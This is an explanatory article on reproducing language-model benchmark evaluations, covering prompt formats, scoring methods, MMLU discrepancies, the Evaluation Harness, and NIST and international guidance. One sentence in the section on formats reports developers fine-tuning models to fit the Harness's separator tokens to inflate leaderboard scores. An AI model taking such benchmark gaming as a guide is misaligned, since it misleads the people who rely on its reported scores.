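# Reproducible evaluation of language models: sharing code, prompts and outputs, and reporting uncertainty

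## What a language model evaluation consists of and what it means to reproduce one

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Researchers evaluate one by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and averaging the scores into a single number. Developers use these numbers to choose between designs during training and to announce finished models, and customers use them to decide which model to use.

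A model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt (the text that goes into the model), the program that reads the answers, the machine and chance, and papers often leave these details out. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, report that they frequently struggled to reproduce published results. They maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source library for running benchmarks, and they advise researchers to share exact prompts and code, publish the model's outputs, read a sample of them and report uncertainty. Other research groups and some government institutes have proposed similar rules. Each rule addresses a particular way two evaluations of the same model can differ, and most of these differences can arise in how a single question is handled.

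### One question, from dataset to score

ARC-Easy is a benchmark of grade-school science questions. One of them is "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?", with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses this question as its example. OLMES is a standard from the Allen Institute for AI that specifies every decision between the stored question and the final score, so it also serves as a list of those decisions.

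The evaluator begins by choosing items. ARC-Easy has 2,376 test questions, and OLMES draws 1,000 of them to save computing time, using a fixed starting number for the random draw so that everyone gets the same thousand. The evaluation code then pours each question into a template:

```
Question: {question}
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

Even the space before each letter is deliberate. Before a model processes text, a component called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words or whole words. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. The extra space makes the "B" in the list the same token as the "B" that should follow "Answer:".

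The code places worked examples above the question, usually five solved questions in the same layout. They show the model what kind of continuation the task calls for without a long instruction. Gu and colleagues picked theirs by hand from the benchmark's training questions and balanced the correct letters, to avoid a set with four As and one B. Open Evals, an evaluation team at Hugging Face, warns in its guide that many models trained for conversation perform terribly if the evaluator ignores the message format they expect or omits a required system prompt, the standing instruction at the start.

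The code sends the whole text to the model, works out which option the model chose, and records 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The benchmark score is the average of these values, but there can be more than one way to compute it. For MMLU, a widely used benchmark with 57 subjects, evaluators can average over all questions or average the 57 subject scores. The second method gives more weight to subjects with fewer questions.

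### Comparing probabilities and reading text

How does the code work out which option the model chose? One method never asks the model to write anything. The code appends a candidate answer *a* to the prompt *q*, looks up the probability the model gives to each of the answer's tokens, and adds the logarithms:

log P(a | q) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | q, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's answer. With the lettered template above, the candidates are just A, B, C and D. The "cloze" format, which dates from the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020, leaves the options out of the prompt and tries each one in the answer slot:

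```
Question: {question}
Answer: basalt

Question: {question}
Answer: iron
```

The same applies to magma and quartz. Cloze suits small models and models early in training, which can often continue a sentence sensibly before they have learned to handle lettered options. It doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

Comparing raw probabilities also favours short answers, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. If one answer is a single token with probability 0.2 and another has three tokens with probability 0.5 each, the short one scores higher, 0.2 against 0.125. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens makes the long one score higher, −0.69 against −1.61. Other evaluators divide by the number of characters or bytes. Another correction subtracts the answer's log-probability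 after the word "Answer:" alone, so that the score measures how much the question raised the answer's probability. Gu and colleagues compared four such options on 15 models and chose one for each benchmark. They divided by characters for ARC-Easy and used the subtraction for the harder ARC-Challenge.

OLMES then runs both the cloze and the lettered format and keeps the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, follows the same rule. The rule is defensible when some of the models being compared cannot yet answer by letter, but readers need to know about it because changing the format alone can move a score by more than twenty points.

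In the other method, the model writes text. The code picks the next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and repeats until it reaches a length limit or a stopping signal. It then searches the text for an answer. Small mistakes can produce wrong scores without any error message. Open Evals describes code models that emit a line break and a tab as one token, so an evaluation set to stop only at a line break token never stops them. A reasoning model writes out long working before its answer, and the code must remove that working before it searches. If the code accepts only "B" and the model writes "The answer is iron", a correct answer scores zero.

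Different evaluation programs can give the same model very different scores on one dataset, as happened with MMLU. Visitors to Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA scored well below its published MMLU result. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences in how three programs scored answers. The benchmark creators' code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, required the model to generate the right letter as text. The Harness, in the version the leaderboard then used, compared the probabilities of full answers, including both the letter and the wording. If a model's most probable next token is the word "Zygote", but it ranks the correct letter above the other three, it earns a point from the creators' code and none from HELM. The Harness maintainers later changed their version to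 match the creators' code, while Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still used generated letters and published every raw prompt and prediction.

### Randomness and access

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the text a model generates. The model computes a raw number zᵢ for each possible token, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most probable tokens, and by convention T = 0 means always taking the most probable one. Above zero, the software draws tokens with a random number generator. Starting the generator from the same number, called the seed, makes the sequence of draws repeatable, at least on the same system. Gundersen (2020), in *The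 Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, notes that the same experiment can produce different outcomes when the hardware, operating system or compiler settings change.

Evaluators control these things only if they run the model themselves. They can do so with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters for download. They can then keep the software unchanged, read every probability and save a copy of the model. Many leading models are available only through a company's application programming interface (API). The evaluator sends text over the internet and receives text back, and the company decides what else to expose.

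Companies have been giving users less access to models' log-probabilities and sampling settings. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's forum quote an error message about log-probabilities being unavailable for reasoning models, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Cloze scoring is impossible for models without log-probabilities. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature and two related settings, so a paper that reported "temperature 0" for that model would be describing a setting that had no effect.

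Outsiders also cannot keep a copy of a model that is available only through an API. Biderman and colleagues point out that such a model may differ from the published version without notice, and that OpenAI's withdrawal of code-davinci-002 in January 2024 made at least hundreds of studies impossible to repeat. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists shutdown dates for dozens of models. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after about sixteen months.

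### The Key Problem

Most of the examples so far are multiple-choice questions because these are easy to mark. Without the options, the question about Earth's core has many right answers, such as "iron", "mostly iron, with some nickel" and "an iron alloy". A program that compares strings can't recognise, as a person would, that all three deserve credit. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best available tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are "the very models we are seeking to evaluate".

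Evaluators have found three ways around this problem, each with a drawback. The first is to limit which answers count, by using multiple choice or matching against a reference answer. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it changes the task. Picking iron from four materials is easier than naming it unprompted, and probability scoring can credit a model for an answer it would never have written, as in the Zygote case.

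Researchers can also use a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges can grade free text and cost far less than people, but Biderman and colleagues cite several studies that found flaws in them. Judges also make evaluations harder to reproduce, because the judge's version, prompt and settings become part of the evaluation. If the judge is accessed through an API and the provider withdraws it, nobody can repeat the same evaluation, even when the model under test is still available. Older automatic measures such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, avoid that dependence but reward similar wording rather than similar meaning.

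Alternatively, researchers can pay people to grade the outputs. Using expert graders is the closest to a direct solution, but it is slow and too expensive for smaller research groups. Human grades can also be biased, especially on complex judgements such as whether a text is factually correct. Training the graders helps but adds to the cost.

Some tasks avoid this problem. A chess program can detect when a game has ended, and a test suite can run the code that a model wrote. But the tests may still miss edge cases and pass a faulty program.

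### Rerunning, re-scoring and reproducing

People use "reproduce" to mean at least three things. Rerunning a study means executing its original code again and comparing the numbers. Re-scoring it means computing new scores from its published outputs without querying the model. Reproducing it, in Gundersen's definition, means that independent investigators reach the same conclusions by following the documentation the original team shared.

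Gundersen sees little value in simply rerunning code. If another team runs the same program on the same hardware, the only change is that "someone else pushes a button". Using a different machine with different supporting software introduces some variation, which makes the rerun a real but modest test. Gundersen's view seems a little harsh for language models, because so many settings go unreported that a successful rerun at least shows that the shared files are complete and produce the number in the paper.

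Re-scoring existing outputs is more limited, but it is the only option once a model has been withdrawn. Other researchers can use the outputs to correct a faulty answer-matching rule, try another metric or calculate a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates), but they cannot learn what the model would have done with a different prompt.

A study can be reproduced even if the numbers differ, and Gundersen distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility. Suppose a paper concludes that model X beats model Y on ARC-Easy. The study is outcome reproducible if a second team obtains the same answers from both models. It is analysis reproducible if some answers change but the same comparison of accuracies still puts X ahead. It is interpretation reproducible if the analysis also differs, perhaps because it uses another metric, but still supports the conclusion.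 Only the last two degrees are realistic for most evaluations that involve sampling.

A separate scale, from Gundersen, distinguishes four types by what the original investigators share with the second team. The last column applies these types to a benchmark study.

| Type | Shared | Left for the second team to supply |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Report only | Items, prompts and scoring program |
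| R2 Code | Report and code | Items |
| R3 Data | Report and data | Prompt-building and scoring program |
| R4 Experiment | Report, code and data | Nothing, in principle |

"Data" here includes the outputs as well as the test items, and "code" can include the system under study. Read strictly, an evaluation of a closed model never fully reaches R4, however much the evaluators publish, because the company does not release the model. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) later used the four types to sort highly cited AI studies before trying to replicate them. They graded each repeated experiment as identical, consistent or failed. Publishing everything does not guarantee a good grade. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes work that is reproducible in principle, because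 its methods are open, from work whose results are confirmed when someone repeats it.

The table shows a trade-off. The more a team shares, the easier its study is to reproduce, but reproducing a finding from the report alone is stronger evidence for it, since the finding has then held up with new code and perhaps new data. However, if a second team writes its own prompts and scoring program and gets a different result, it cannot tell whether the original finding was fragile or whether its own version differed from the original in some unreported detail. Biderman and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to rebuild an evaluation from scratch without introducing such differences. They add that prompts printed in a paper are a poor substitute for the code, because they are often incorrect or tidied up for human readers. Gundersen favours full sharing, because a team that has everything can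 replace one part at a time, such as the prompt template, and see whether the conclusion holds.

### Reproducible scores that measure the wrong thing

Validity is separate from reproducibility. Biderman and colleagues consider a benchmark valid to the extent that its score tracks the real-world ability it stands for. They say they built the Harness to give consistent measurements whether or not a benchmark is valid.

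A score can be repeatable but invalid. Rerunning an evaluation won't correct a score inflated by test questions in the model's training data, or an answer key that marks a wrong option as correct. The question format can also make a repeatable score misleading. On ARC-Challenge, Biderman and colleagues measured the model Falcon-7B at about 26% with lettered options, roughly what guessing would achieve, and 40% with the cloze format. Another laboratory using the same code should get 26% again, but that figure is a misleading measure of what Falcon-7B had learned about science, since the model's difficulty was at least partly with the letters.

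Sharing the code and test items helps indirectly, because a critic can use them to find errors in the answer key. Gundersen distinguishes reproducing an experiment, which raises confidence in its result, from corroborating a hypothesis, which requires new and different experiments. Rerunning ARC-Easy faithfully a hundred times adds no further support to the claim that a model understands science, but testing the model on new questions written by other people in another format might.

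## The published guidelines and what they require

In May 2024 Biderman and colleagues set out five rules for evaluating language models: share exact prompts and code, don't copy results from other implementations, provide the model's outputs, analyse those outputs qualitatively, and measure and report uncertainty. Government institutes published longer guidance in 2026. The two sets of guidelines agree on most points but differ on how much an evaluator should make public. Evaluators also disagree about whether every model should get the same prompt.

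### The five rules

The rule on prompts and code requires evaluators to release the program that ran the evaluation and identify its exact version. Programmers usually identify a version by its commit hash, a string of characters that the version-control system Git computes from a saved state of a project. Two people who use the same hash get the same files. The code also records choices that look too minor to write down, such as the space before each letter in an ARC-Easy prompt.

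Biderman and colleagues advise authors who present a new model not to copy competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports unless they can confirm that the same code produced the copied scores and their own. They also want authors to label any score they do copy. Authors often copy scores because running every competitor costs money. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral AI did not report how it had tested its model Mixtral on ARC-Challenge. Biderman and colleagues could not reproduce the published score with the cloze format, but the lettered format gave results consistent with it. In their own runs, without worked examples, Mixtral scored 57% with cloze and 81% with lettered options. Comparing Mistral AI's published score with another model's cloze score would therefore give Mixtral a large lead that came mostly from the format.

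Researchers can re-score published outputs even after a company withdraws the model. Biderman and colleagues add that other researchers can use the outputs to test whether a difference is statistically significant, and that people who cannot afford to run a large model can still study its answers.

The guidelines recommend reading outputs at two points. Before the full run, the evaluator reads a small batch, because bugs in the code that generates text are common and can waste thousands of queries if found later. After the run, the evaluator reads the answers marked wrong to separate the model's mistakes from correct answers that the scoring code missed.

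The last rule addresses the lack of significance tests in most papers on language models. Biderman and colleagues suggest repeating runs with different seeds, or averaging over different sets of worked examples. Where that is too expensive, an evaluator can still estimate from a single run how much the score might vary.

Reporting uncertainty does not make up for ignoring the other rules. Mixtral's MMLU score had a 95% confidence interval of less than one point either side, but the score fell from 67% to 60% when Biderman and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the answer letters. The interval did not account for the change in scoring method because it reflected only the number of questions.

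Version 3 of the paper changes the list. Biderman and colleagues add a call for the field to adopt reporting standards and another for testing models in realistic settings. The second concerns validity more than reproducibility, since a benchmark prompt may not resemble anything a user would type. They also no longer list the release of outputs as a separate rule, which seems a loss. A team could follow the revised list and publish its code and prompts for a model behind an API, yet others would have nothing to check once the company shuts the model down.

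### How the Harness puts the rules into practice

The Harness, whose software package is called lm-eval, keeps the benchmark separate from the model. A benchmark can make only three kinds of request: the probability of a given continuation, the probability of a whole text, or newly generated text up to a stopping point. It can run on any model that supports these requests. The Harness treats the tokenizer as part of the model, so benchmarks use only ordinary text, and the same task definition works for models with different tokenizers.

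Each task has a configuration file. An abbreviated one for ARC-Easy looks like this:

```
task: arc_easy
output_type: multiple_choice
dataset_path: allenai/ai2_arc
dataset_name: ARC-Easy
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices.text}}"
doc_to_target: "{{choices.label.index(answerKey)}}"
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The line `doc_to_text` holds the prompt template, `doc_to_choice` lists the continuations to compare, and `doc_to_target` finds the correct one. This is the cloze format. Biderman and colleagues switched between formats by editing two lines of such a file. Anyone with the file can check the prompt without relying on a paper's description, and can change the format and rerun the task.

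The version number at the bottom goes up whenever the maintainers change something that affects scores, such as by fixing a bug. The Harness prints it with the results. If a paper reports it, later authors can tell whether an old score is comparable with a new one, which is the main exception to the rule against copying. Biderman and colleagues still advise authors to rerun the older models themselves where they can. The number covers only the task definition, so authors can't tell from it whether two teams ran the model on different hardware or whether a company updated the model behind its API.

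Users can run a handful of items and read the results before launching the full evaluation. The Harness can also save a record for every item, which users need for re-scoring and studying errors.

The Language Model Evaluation Harness reports a standard error next to most scores by default. For a simple average, it divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. For other metrics, it can use the bootstrap, which draws many new sets of items from the original set, allowing repeats, recomputes the metric on each, and measures how much the results vary. Both methods estimate how much the score would change if the benchmark's creators had collected different questions of the same kind. Neither covers changes in the prompt or drift in the model over time, which Biderman and colleagues tell users to measure separately.

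The BigScience Workshop, an international research collaboration, tried to measure how scores vary between prompts. Its members connected a version of the Harness to PromptSource, a library of prompt templates, so that researchers could run one benchmark with many wordings. Most papers from the workshop then reported a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Few researchers elsewhere did the same, although the feature is now part of the main version of the Harness.

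### Choosing the default prompt

Someone who adds a benchmark to the Harness usually finds several prompts already in use and has to pick one. The maintainers rank the options in their guidance for contributors. If the people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, the contributor should use it. Otherwise the contributor should use the benchmark creators' official implementation, provided it is clear, and failing that, whatever most evaluators use. If there are several common versions and none is dominant, the maintainers choose among them, again preferring those in papers by model developers.

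The maintainers put developers first because people will compare scores across papers regardless of their advice. Those comparisons do less harm if the Harness follows the most common convention.

Making developers' common set-up the default, as the Harness does, is a sensible way to limit the damage from copied results, though it implies that the rule against copying them often fails in practice. It works only when outsiders know what the developers did. Mistral AI reported its ARC-Challenge score without the set-up, so there was no stated convention to follow. Developers also have a reason to adopt a format if it makes their recent models look better, and once enough of them did, the Harness would make it the default. The benchmark's creators have less to gain from high scores and usually know best what they meant to test, yet the Harness ranks their version second.

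The ranking suits a library whose users mostly want to compare a new model with published numbers. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how much science a model has learned, though they can see the choice in the configuration file.

### Government guidance

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidelines are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems. They should still be treated as a draft, because other institutes were citing the initial public version in July 2026. In November, NIST requested comments on a separate draft about evaluating uplift,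 which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

AI 800-2 covers the stages of an evaluation in order: setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wants evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It is more tentative about outputs, suggesting that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and classing the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. NIST also published a companion report on statistical methods, AI 800-3, in February 2026.

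Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the release of transcripts and argues that nobody can properly assess an AI agent's safety without them. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, and its final score can hide a harmful step along the way. The Princeton researchers also want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per item as a setting that evaluators balance against cost. In their own work, the researchers run each task five times. An agent with a 70% success rate might always fail the same 30% of tasks, in which case its owner can fix the failures or avoid those tasks, or it might fail different tasks on every run. Evaluators can't tell which is true from a single run.

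The most concrete official guidance comes from a group of government bodies. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its British member announced the group's first best-practice document on 23 July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul, in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document itself, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks and score them automatically. The Network builds on the NIST draft and adds detail on which records to keep:

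| Record | Why an evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Task logs, with all inputs, outputs and actions | An average score can hide bugs and cheating |
| Judge logs | The judge can make its own mistakes |
| Model version and provider | Two companies can serve the same model with different limits on text length or different numerical precision |
| Commit hash of the evaluation code | It identifies the exact program |
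| Prompt templates, sampling settings and reasoning effort | More reasoning generally raises scores and costs more |
| Whether safeguards were on | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Purpose of each run | Someone could mistake a debugging run for the final test |

The Network asks evaluators to keep these logs but does not ask them to publish the logs. It warns that badly organised runs lead to conclusions that third parties cannot verify. But the logs help outsiders only if the evaluator later agrees to share them. Biderman and colleagues asked for much more on this point in 2024.

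The Network also recommends dividing the benchmark items into three groups with no overlap, so that none is used both to adjust the prompt and to compute the final score. The evaluator explores by hand with two to five items, tunes the prompt and settings on roughly 70–80% of the benchmark, and computes the reported score on the remaining 20–30%, without looking at those items beforehand. According to the Network, failing to separate the items is among the most common and most consequential mistakes in this work. An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until the score on certain questions goes up may only have found wording that suits those questions.

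This precaution makes the final score less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the model answers 80% correctly. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points if all the items count, and about 2.5 if only 250 do. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items matters more, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can leave most of it for the final test.

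The Network advises evaluators to run the exploratory items first and compare the results with the developer's reported figures. A large discrepancy may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version of the model or that the message format is wrong. This is consistent with the rule against copying published scores, because evaluators use the developer's figures only as a check and don't include them in the results table.

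ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation and science department, recommends as much openness as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. Biderman and colleagues' five rules don't cover conflicts of interest, though a reader may want to know, for instance, that the developer paid for the evaluation.

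ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may not be any better. For free-text answers graded by a judge model, ISED recommends that evaluators publish the judge's version and prompt and report how much people checked its grades.

For some developers, the European Union has gone beyond advice. The safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Network cites in a footnote, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator tested and not a flaw in the test, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and signing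 gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The requirement is stronger than anything in the NIST draft, but a company might demonstrate reproducibility to a regulator or an outside auditor with material that the public never sees.

### Standard forms for reporting

An evaluator who wants to follow all this guidance still has to decide where to publish the information. Developers and researchers report results in papers, blog posts, leaderboards and model cards (documents that describe a released model), which use incompatible formats and often omit details readers need.

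Evaluation Cards, a format released in June 2026, put the information into a common structure. Specialists and general readers can choose different views of the same card. A monitoring tool from the same developers applies the format to 101,843 existing results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and shows systematic gaps in what evaluators report. The results average fewer than 18 per model, so most pairs of models have few benchmarks in common.

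A standard form makes an omission obvious because it leaves a blank field, whereas a reader of continuous prose has to notice that the temperature was never mentioned. But a form contains only what someone chose to enter, so a reader still needs the code and outputs to check that the prompt on the form is the one the program sent.

### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

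Biderman and colleagues favour using the same prompts for every model unless there is a good reason not to, and they oppose tuning the prompt for only one model. If a developer spends two weeks improving the prompt for its own model and gives each competitor a standard template, the results reflect that effort as well as the models' abilities. A fixed prompt also gives evaluators less room to try many versions and report the most flattering one.

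A fixed prompt can suit one model much better than another. On ARC-Challenge, Falcon-7B trailed Llama-2-7B by about 3 points with the cloze format and by about 17 with lettered options, though both comparisons used identical prompts for the two models. The evaluator therefore still influences the result by choosing the prompt. Models trained for conversation can't be given completely identical text, because each expects its own message format.

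The argument for adjusting the prompt is strongest when evaluators are trying to find out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. If a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, a low score from an awkward prompt is dangerously reassuring, because an attacker would try other prompts. The Network argues that testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

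Elicitation has no natural stopping point, though, and searching for the best prompt can inflate the score by luck alone. If twenty prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of 2 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 3.7 points above the true value. The evaluator would probably conclude that one prompt was better when none was. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh items removes this bias, so the Network's separation of tuning and test items is especially important for elicitation.

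The Network proposes that evaluators always score every model's outputs with the same criteria and the same judge. Whether they should also generate the outputs in the same way depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who plans to put an existing prompt into a product should use that prompt for every model, while someone looking for the limits of a model's abilities should adapt the prompt to the model. NIST similarly lists both comparability and performance optimisation among its principles for designing an evaluation.

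Both sides ask evaluators to disclose their prompt engineering. Biderman and colleagues want them to say how much they did. The Network wants a record of each change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings the evaluator tried and discarded. With that record, a reader can see whether one model got fifty attempts and another got two. A published tuned prompt is no harder to reproduce than a standard one, so the dispute is mainly about fairness.

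Disclosing that the second model got less attention doesn't make the comparison equal, because readers still don't know what it would have scored with more. An evaluator with enough resources should probably report two scores for each model, one from a shared prompt and one after a fixed amount of tuning. The gap between them would indicate how much a user could gain by working on the prompt. Reporting results over many prompts, as the BigScience researchers did, also avoids basing the comparison on a single prompt.

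### Cost, internal software and secrecy

Following the guidelines takes a lot of work. Five attempts per item cost about five times as much as one, and rerunning every competing model can cost more than testing the new one. People also have to check a sample of the judge's grades. The Network acknowledges that third-party evaluators often have little money but does not say which practices they should prioritize.

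The practices vary widely in how much time and money they take. Recording a commit hash takes seconds, and the Harness already computes standard errors and can save outputs. Reading twenty answers before a full run may well save money. A small team that does all of this might still be unable to repeat every test five times, but it can report that it ran each item once. Publishing outputs also saves others money, because re-scoring them needs no new queries.

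Large developers' evaluation code often depends on private systems for storing models and distributing work across machines, so releasing it would take considerable effort and outsiders might not be able to run it. As the design of the Harness suggests, they could keep the prompt, answer extraction and scoring rule separate from the code that calls the model, and release those three parts. The Network recommends code in interchangeable modules for similar reasons, along with shared frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot. Even if nobody outside the company could run the released code, readers could see which answers it counts as correct. The private code could still contain a mistake, such as cutting off long answers, and the outputs would be the best place to look for it.

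The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, partly because it is sometimes justified. ISED lists three kinds of material evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous information in the test items, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. It suggests giving different groups different levels of access. The public might get a description of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the developer would receive the detailed findings about its own model. To keep test questions out of training data, ISED recommends holding back part of the test set, and suggests that this part would have to be large to make much difference.

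Under this arrangement the public has to trust whoever saw the full material, so disclosing conflicts of interest matters more. Commercial advantage is not among ISED's reasons for withholding material. A company could object that its prompts were expensive to develop and that competitors would copy them. This may be true of prompts inside a product, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold the prompt behind a publicly announced benchmark score, because the company is asking readers to compare its model with others and the prompt affects the score. If the company won't release that prompt, it could at least publish a second score obtained with a standard prompt.

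## Experiments that change the prompt, the code or the server and keep the model

If a score changes while the model and the questions stay the same, the cause must be the prompt, the evaluation code, the server or chance. Experiments that keep the model and questions fixed are the most direct evidence that evaluators should share their exact prompts and code. The best-known ones used models from 2022 and 2023, so their results may not hold for newer models.

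### One benchmark in two formats

Biderman and colleagues gave five open models the ARC-Challenge questions without worked examples, once in the cloze format and once with lettered options. Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% with cloze to 81.3% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, about the score from guessing, and Llama-2-7B stayed near 43%. No single correction converts cloze scores into lettered ones, because the change differs between models in direction as well as size.

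Suppose an author copies GPT-NeoX's cloze score from an old paper and then tests Falcon-7B with letters. The results table would show GPT-NeoX ahead by 12 points, 38% to 26%. Both scores would be accurate, but the gap would not appear if both models were tested in the same format. Falcon-7B leads by about two points with cloze, and the two models are level at chance with letters.

Confidence intervals don't show how much a score depends on the prompt format. On ARC-Easy, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% with cloze and 26.5% with letters, each with a 95% interval of about 1.8 points either side. A reader who saw only one of these results would think the score was accurate to within two points, although using the other format changes it by 46. Adding more questions narrows the interval but doesn't reveal this difference, because the format affects every question in the run.

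Biderman and colleagues looked at GPT-NeoX's outputs and concluded that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They note that if this format had become standard in 2020, they might have decided that the model's training data was garbage and wasted many hours looking for the fault. Some developers have also exploited the format by fine-tuning their models to suit the separator tokens in a particular version of the Harness, which raised their leaderboard scores without improving the abilities the benchmark was meant to measure.

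### Three programs for MMLU

Hugging Face ran eight models through the three MMLU programs that had caused the confusion over LLaMA's score. These are the results for six of them, in per cent:

| Model | HELM | Benchmark creators' code | Harness, early 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
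| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B ranked first with the Harness and third with the other two programs. The Harness also narrowed the range of scores. LLaMA-65B led LLaMA-7B by about 15 points with the Harness and by nearly 30 with the other programs, while models that scored near chance with the other programs scored several points higher with the Harness. Someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the Harness would have got 48.8%, compared it with a published score of almost 64%, and looked for a mistake in the training.

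The comparison doesn't isolate the scoring rule, because the prompts differed slightly too. The Harness added the word "Choices:" and left out the opening line that named the subject. The order of the five worked examples could also vary, which Hugging Face did not investigate. But HELM and the creators' code used slightly different prompts as well, and the scores from those two never differed by more than 2.4 points. The more likely cause of the larger differences is therefore that the Harness compares the probabilities of full answers. The same change in scoring lowered Mixtral's score by about seven points.

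Two evaluators who agree on every answer can still report different totals. Take an invented benchmark with 900 law questions and 100 astronomy questions:

| Model | Law | Astronomy | Average over questions | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 90% | 63.0% | 75.0% |
| Y | 66% | 70% | 66.4% | 68.0% |

Y wins if every question counts equally, and X wins if every subject does. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023), a visitor to the leaderboard's forum, reported running the Harness command that Hugging Face had published and averaging the subject scores, but the result didn't match the leaderboard. The leaderboard team replied that it processed the Harness's output with its own software, which the published command didn't include.

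### What a printed prompt leaves out

A reader who sees any of the three MMLU prompts in full still can't tell whether the program compared letters, compared full answers or read generated text, or how it averaged the results. Many papers refer readers to the set-up in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which described most of its evaluations thoroughly but came without code. According to Biderman and colleagues, later researchers added adjustments that became common practice, and newcomers have no easy way to learn about them.

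The text a model receives may differ from what the author typed. Models trained for conversation come with a chat template, a small file that wraps the user's text in the model's own message format. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* covers how to get Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to call external tools properly. The post advises using copies of the model with a chat template newer than a particular commit. An evaluator could publish the same prompt before and after that update, although the model would receive different text.

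Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* shows how little evaluators have standardised even a test with a simple format, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The Harness asks the model to think step by step, sends no system prompt and uses temperature 0 by default for models behind an API. OpenAI's simple-evals library requires the response to end with a line in a set form, uses temperature 0.5, and chooses the system prompt according to the model. The code OpenAI released with its open model gpt-oss uses a different prompt and a default temperature of 1.0. If an author wrote only "we followed OpenAI's set-up", a reader would not know which prompt the author used.

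### Many prompts instead of one

If the choice of prompt is partly arbitrary, an evaluator can run several prompts and report the spread of scores, as the BigScience researchers did. Readers can then see whether one model beats another with most wordings or only with one.

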